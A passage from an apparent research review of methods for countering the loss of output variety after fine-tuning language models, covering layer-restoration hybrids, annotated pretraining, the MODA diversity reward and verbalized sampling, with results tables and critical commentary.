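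Across poems, stories and jokes, the hybrids of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models increased variety, measured by embedding distance, by 42.5% on average, while a judging model's quality scores fell by 2.1%. Averaging all the weights of the base and tuned models increased variety by only 27.3% and lowered quality scores by 6.0%. Raising the temperature to 1.5 did not remove the hybrids' advantage.

The strongest evidence comes from 40 questions with many correct answers, such as a request to name a US national park. The hybrids gave 2.7 times as many different correct answers on average, while the share of answers that were correct fell by only 1.8%. Errors therefore cannot account for most of the added variety.

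The choice of layers also mattered. Restoring the same number of layers at the start of the model changed little, and restoring them at the end could damage accuracy. This suggests that some layers contribute more than others to mode collapse, although all three models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The results on mathematics are harder to interpret because Zhang and colleagues used only problems that the tuned model had failed under greedy decoding, a selection that favours almost any change to the model.

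### Keeping pretraining's choice of subject

Demonstrations teach a model how to write a good answer, but they also teach it which kinds of answer to give. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two. They label each passage of pretraining text with short tags that describe its content, such as its topic, location and characters. During SFT, tags for the response come between the prompt and the response, but the loss doesn't include them. The model therefore learns to write a response that fits the tags, without being directly trained on which tags to choose. When it answers a new prompt, it writes its own tags and then a response that fits them.

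The researchers pretrained small models from scratch and asked them for stories. Another model labelled features such as genre and location, and the table shows the average entropy of those labels. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Parameters | Base model | Ordinary SFT | With annotations | Share of loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
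| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

Without tags at inference, the largest model's score fell from 8.30 to 7.01, close to that of ordinary SFT. The model had kept its variety but showed most of it only when tags were used.

On standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the two kinds of model averaged within about 1.4 points of each other. These tests are a weak measure of story quality, and one published example drifts from rising crime to a decline in "the medical field" within a sentence. The method also requires developers to label the pretraining text and repeat pretraining, so it is a poor remedy for existing models.

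Springer and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the 2.5-billion-parameter model on sets of about 200,000 stories, covering 5, 14 or 48 topics in equal proportions. After ordinary SFT, copies trained on more topics wrote more varied stories, which helps to explain the original loss of variety. The comparison of Olmo 3's training lines could not isolate the effect of training-set variety. Models trained with annotations were less sensitive to the number of topics, and in a similar test, varying the narrative personas had almost no effect on them.

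### Rewarding answers for being different

MODA, the method in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), scores answers in groups, whereas a usual reward model scores each answer separately. The model answers each prompt six times, each time with a system prompt that assigns it a different numbered role. Every answer receives a reward for quality. An answer that is good enough compared with the original model's answers to that prompt also receives a reward for its embedding distance from the most similar other answer in the group. MARA, by contrast, rewards good texts to which the reference model assigns low probability, whether or not they resemble one another.

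A user can get varied answers by requesting different roles, while a prompt with no role gets a single conventional answer. In 100 attempts to name a shade of blue, the trained Qwen3-8B named 40 different shades, up from 18 before training. Different roles do not always produce very different ideas. When the prompt asked for a well-received book, the answers from four of the six roles were *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*.

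The table compares Qwen3-8B before and after MODA training. Quality scales differ between tasks.

| Task | Embedding distance | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended requests, reasoning off | 0.22 → 0.47 | 4.58 → 5.47 |
| Scientific hypotheses, reasoning off | 0.14 → 0.55 | 4.03 → 3.80 |
| Future research papers, reasoning off | 0.16 → 0.18 | 4.25 → 3.96 |
| Open-ended requests, reasoning on | 0.26 → 0.80 | 4.90 → 3.39 |
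| Scientific hypotheses, reasoning on | 0.16 → 0.88 | 3.93 → 3.71 |
| Future research papers, reasoning on | 0.14 → 0.19 | 3.79 → 3.68 |

MODA clearly improved both variety and quality only on open-ended requests with reasoning off. With reasoning on, variety rose further but quality fell by almost a third. The largest gain the paper highlights, a 265% rise in embedding distance, comes from another set of requests. For those, the paper reports accuracy on general benchmarks instead of scoring the quality of the answers directly. With reasoning off and no roles, that accuracy rose from 62.9% to 73.2%, mostly because of gains on two of the seven tests.

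Embedding distance was 77% higher after MODA training than when the original model was only prompted with the same numbered roles. Training only for quality produced less variety than the role prompts did, while training only for variety made answers given under the roles much less accurate. *PRISM* (2026) also lets users ask for variety when they want it, and reports that this keeps a model's attempts varied during reinforcement learning on mathematics and code.

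### How much can prompting repair?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that training data determine the loss of variety and that changes at inference alone cannot reverse it. The main inference change they tested was suppressing the Think models' written reasoning, which had little effect outside summarisation. This result does not show that other prompts would fail.

Verbalized sampling restores some variety without changing the weights, so the conclusion is wrong if it means that prompting cannot restore any. But there is good evidence that prompting cannot restore all of it. By the measure used in the paper that introduced verbalized sampling, the method recovered only two thirds of the base model's diversity. Springer and colleagues asked tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with up to 72 billion parameters, to write several stories in one conversation. This increased variety, but the base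 models' stories were still more varied.

Zhang and colleagues made the most direct comparison by combining layer restoration with verbalized sampling. The hybrids gave a wider range of correct answers than the tuned models, even when both listed answers with probabilities. This suggests that the prompt had not brought out everything the base model could offer, since restoring its layers should otherwise have added little.

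The size of the remaining gap is uncertain. Karouzos and colleagues compared independent answers from models with 7 billion parameters. Much of the evidence for verbalized sampling comes from larger models writing lists, which lets them avoid repeating earlier answers. Since verbalized sampling helped larger models more, it might do less for Olmo 3. A direct test would use it on the Think and Instruct models, draw one answer at random from each list, and compare the number of different correct answers with the base model's.
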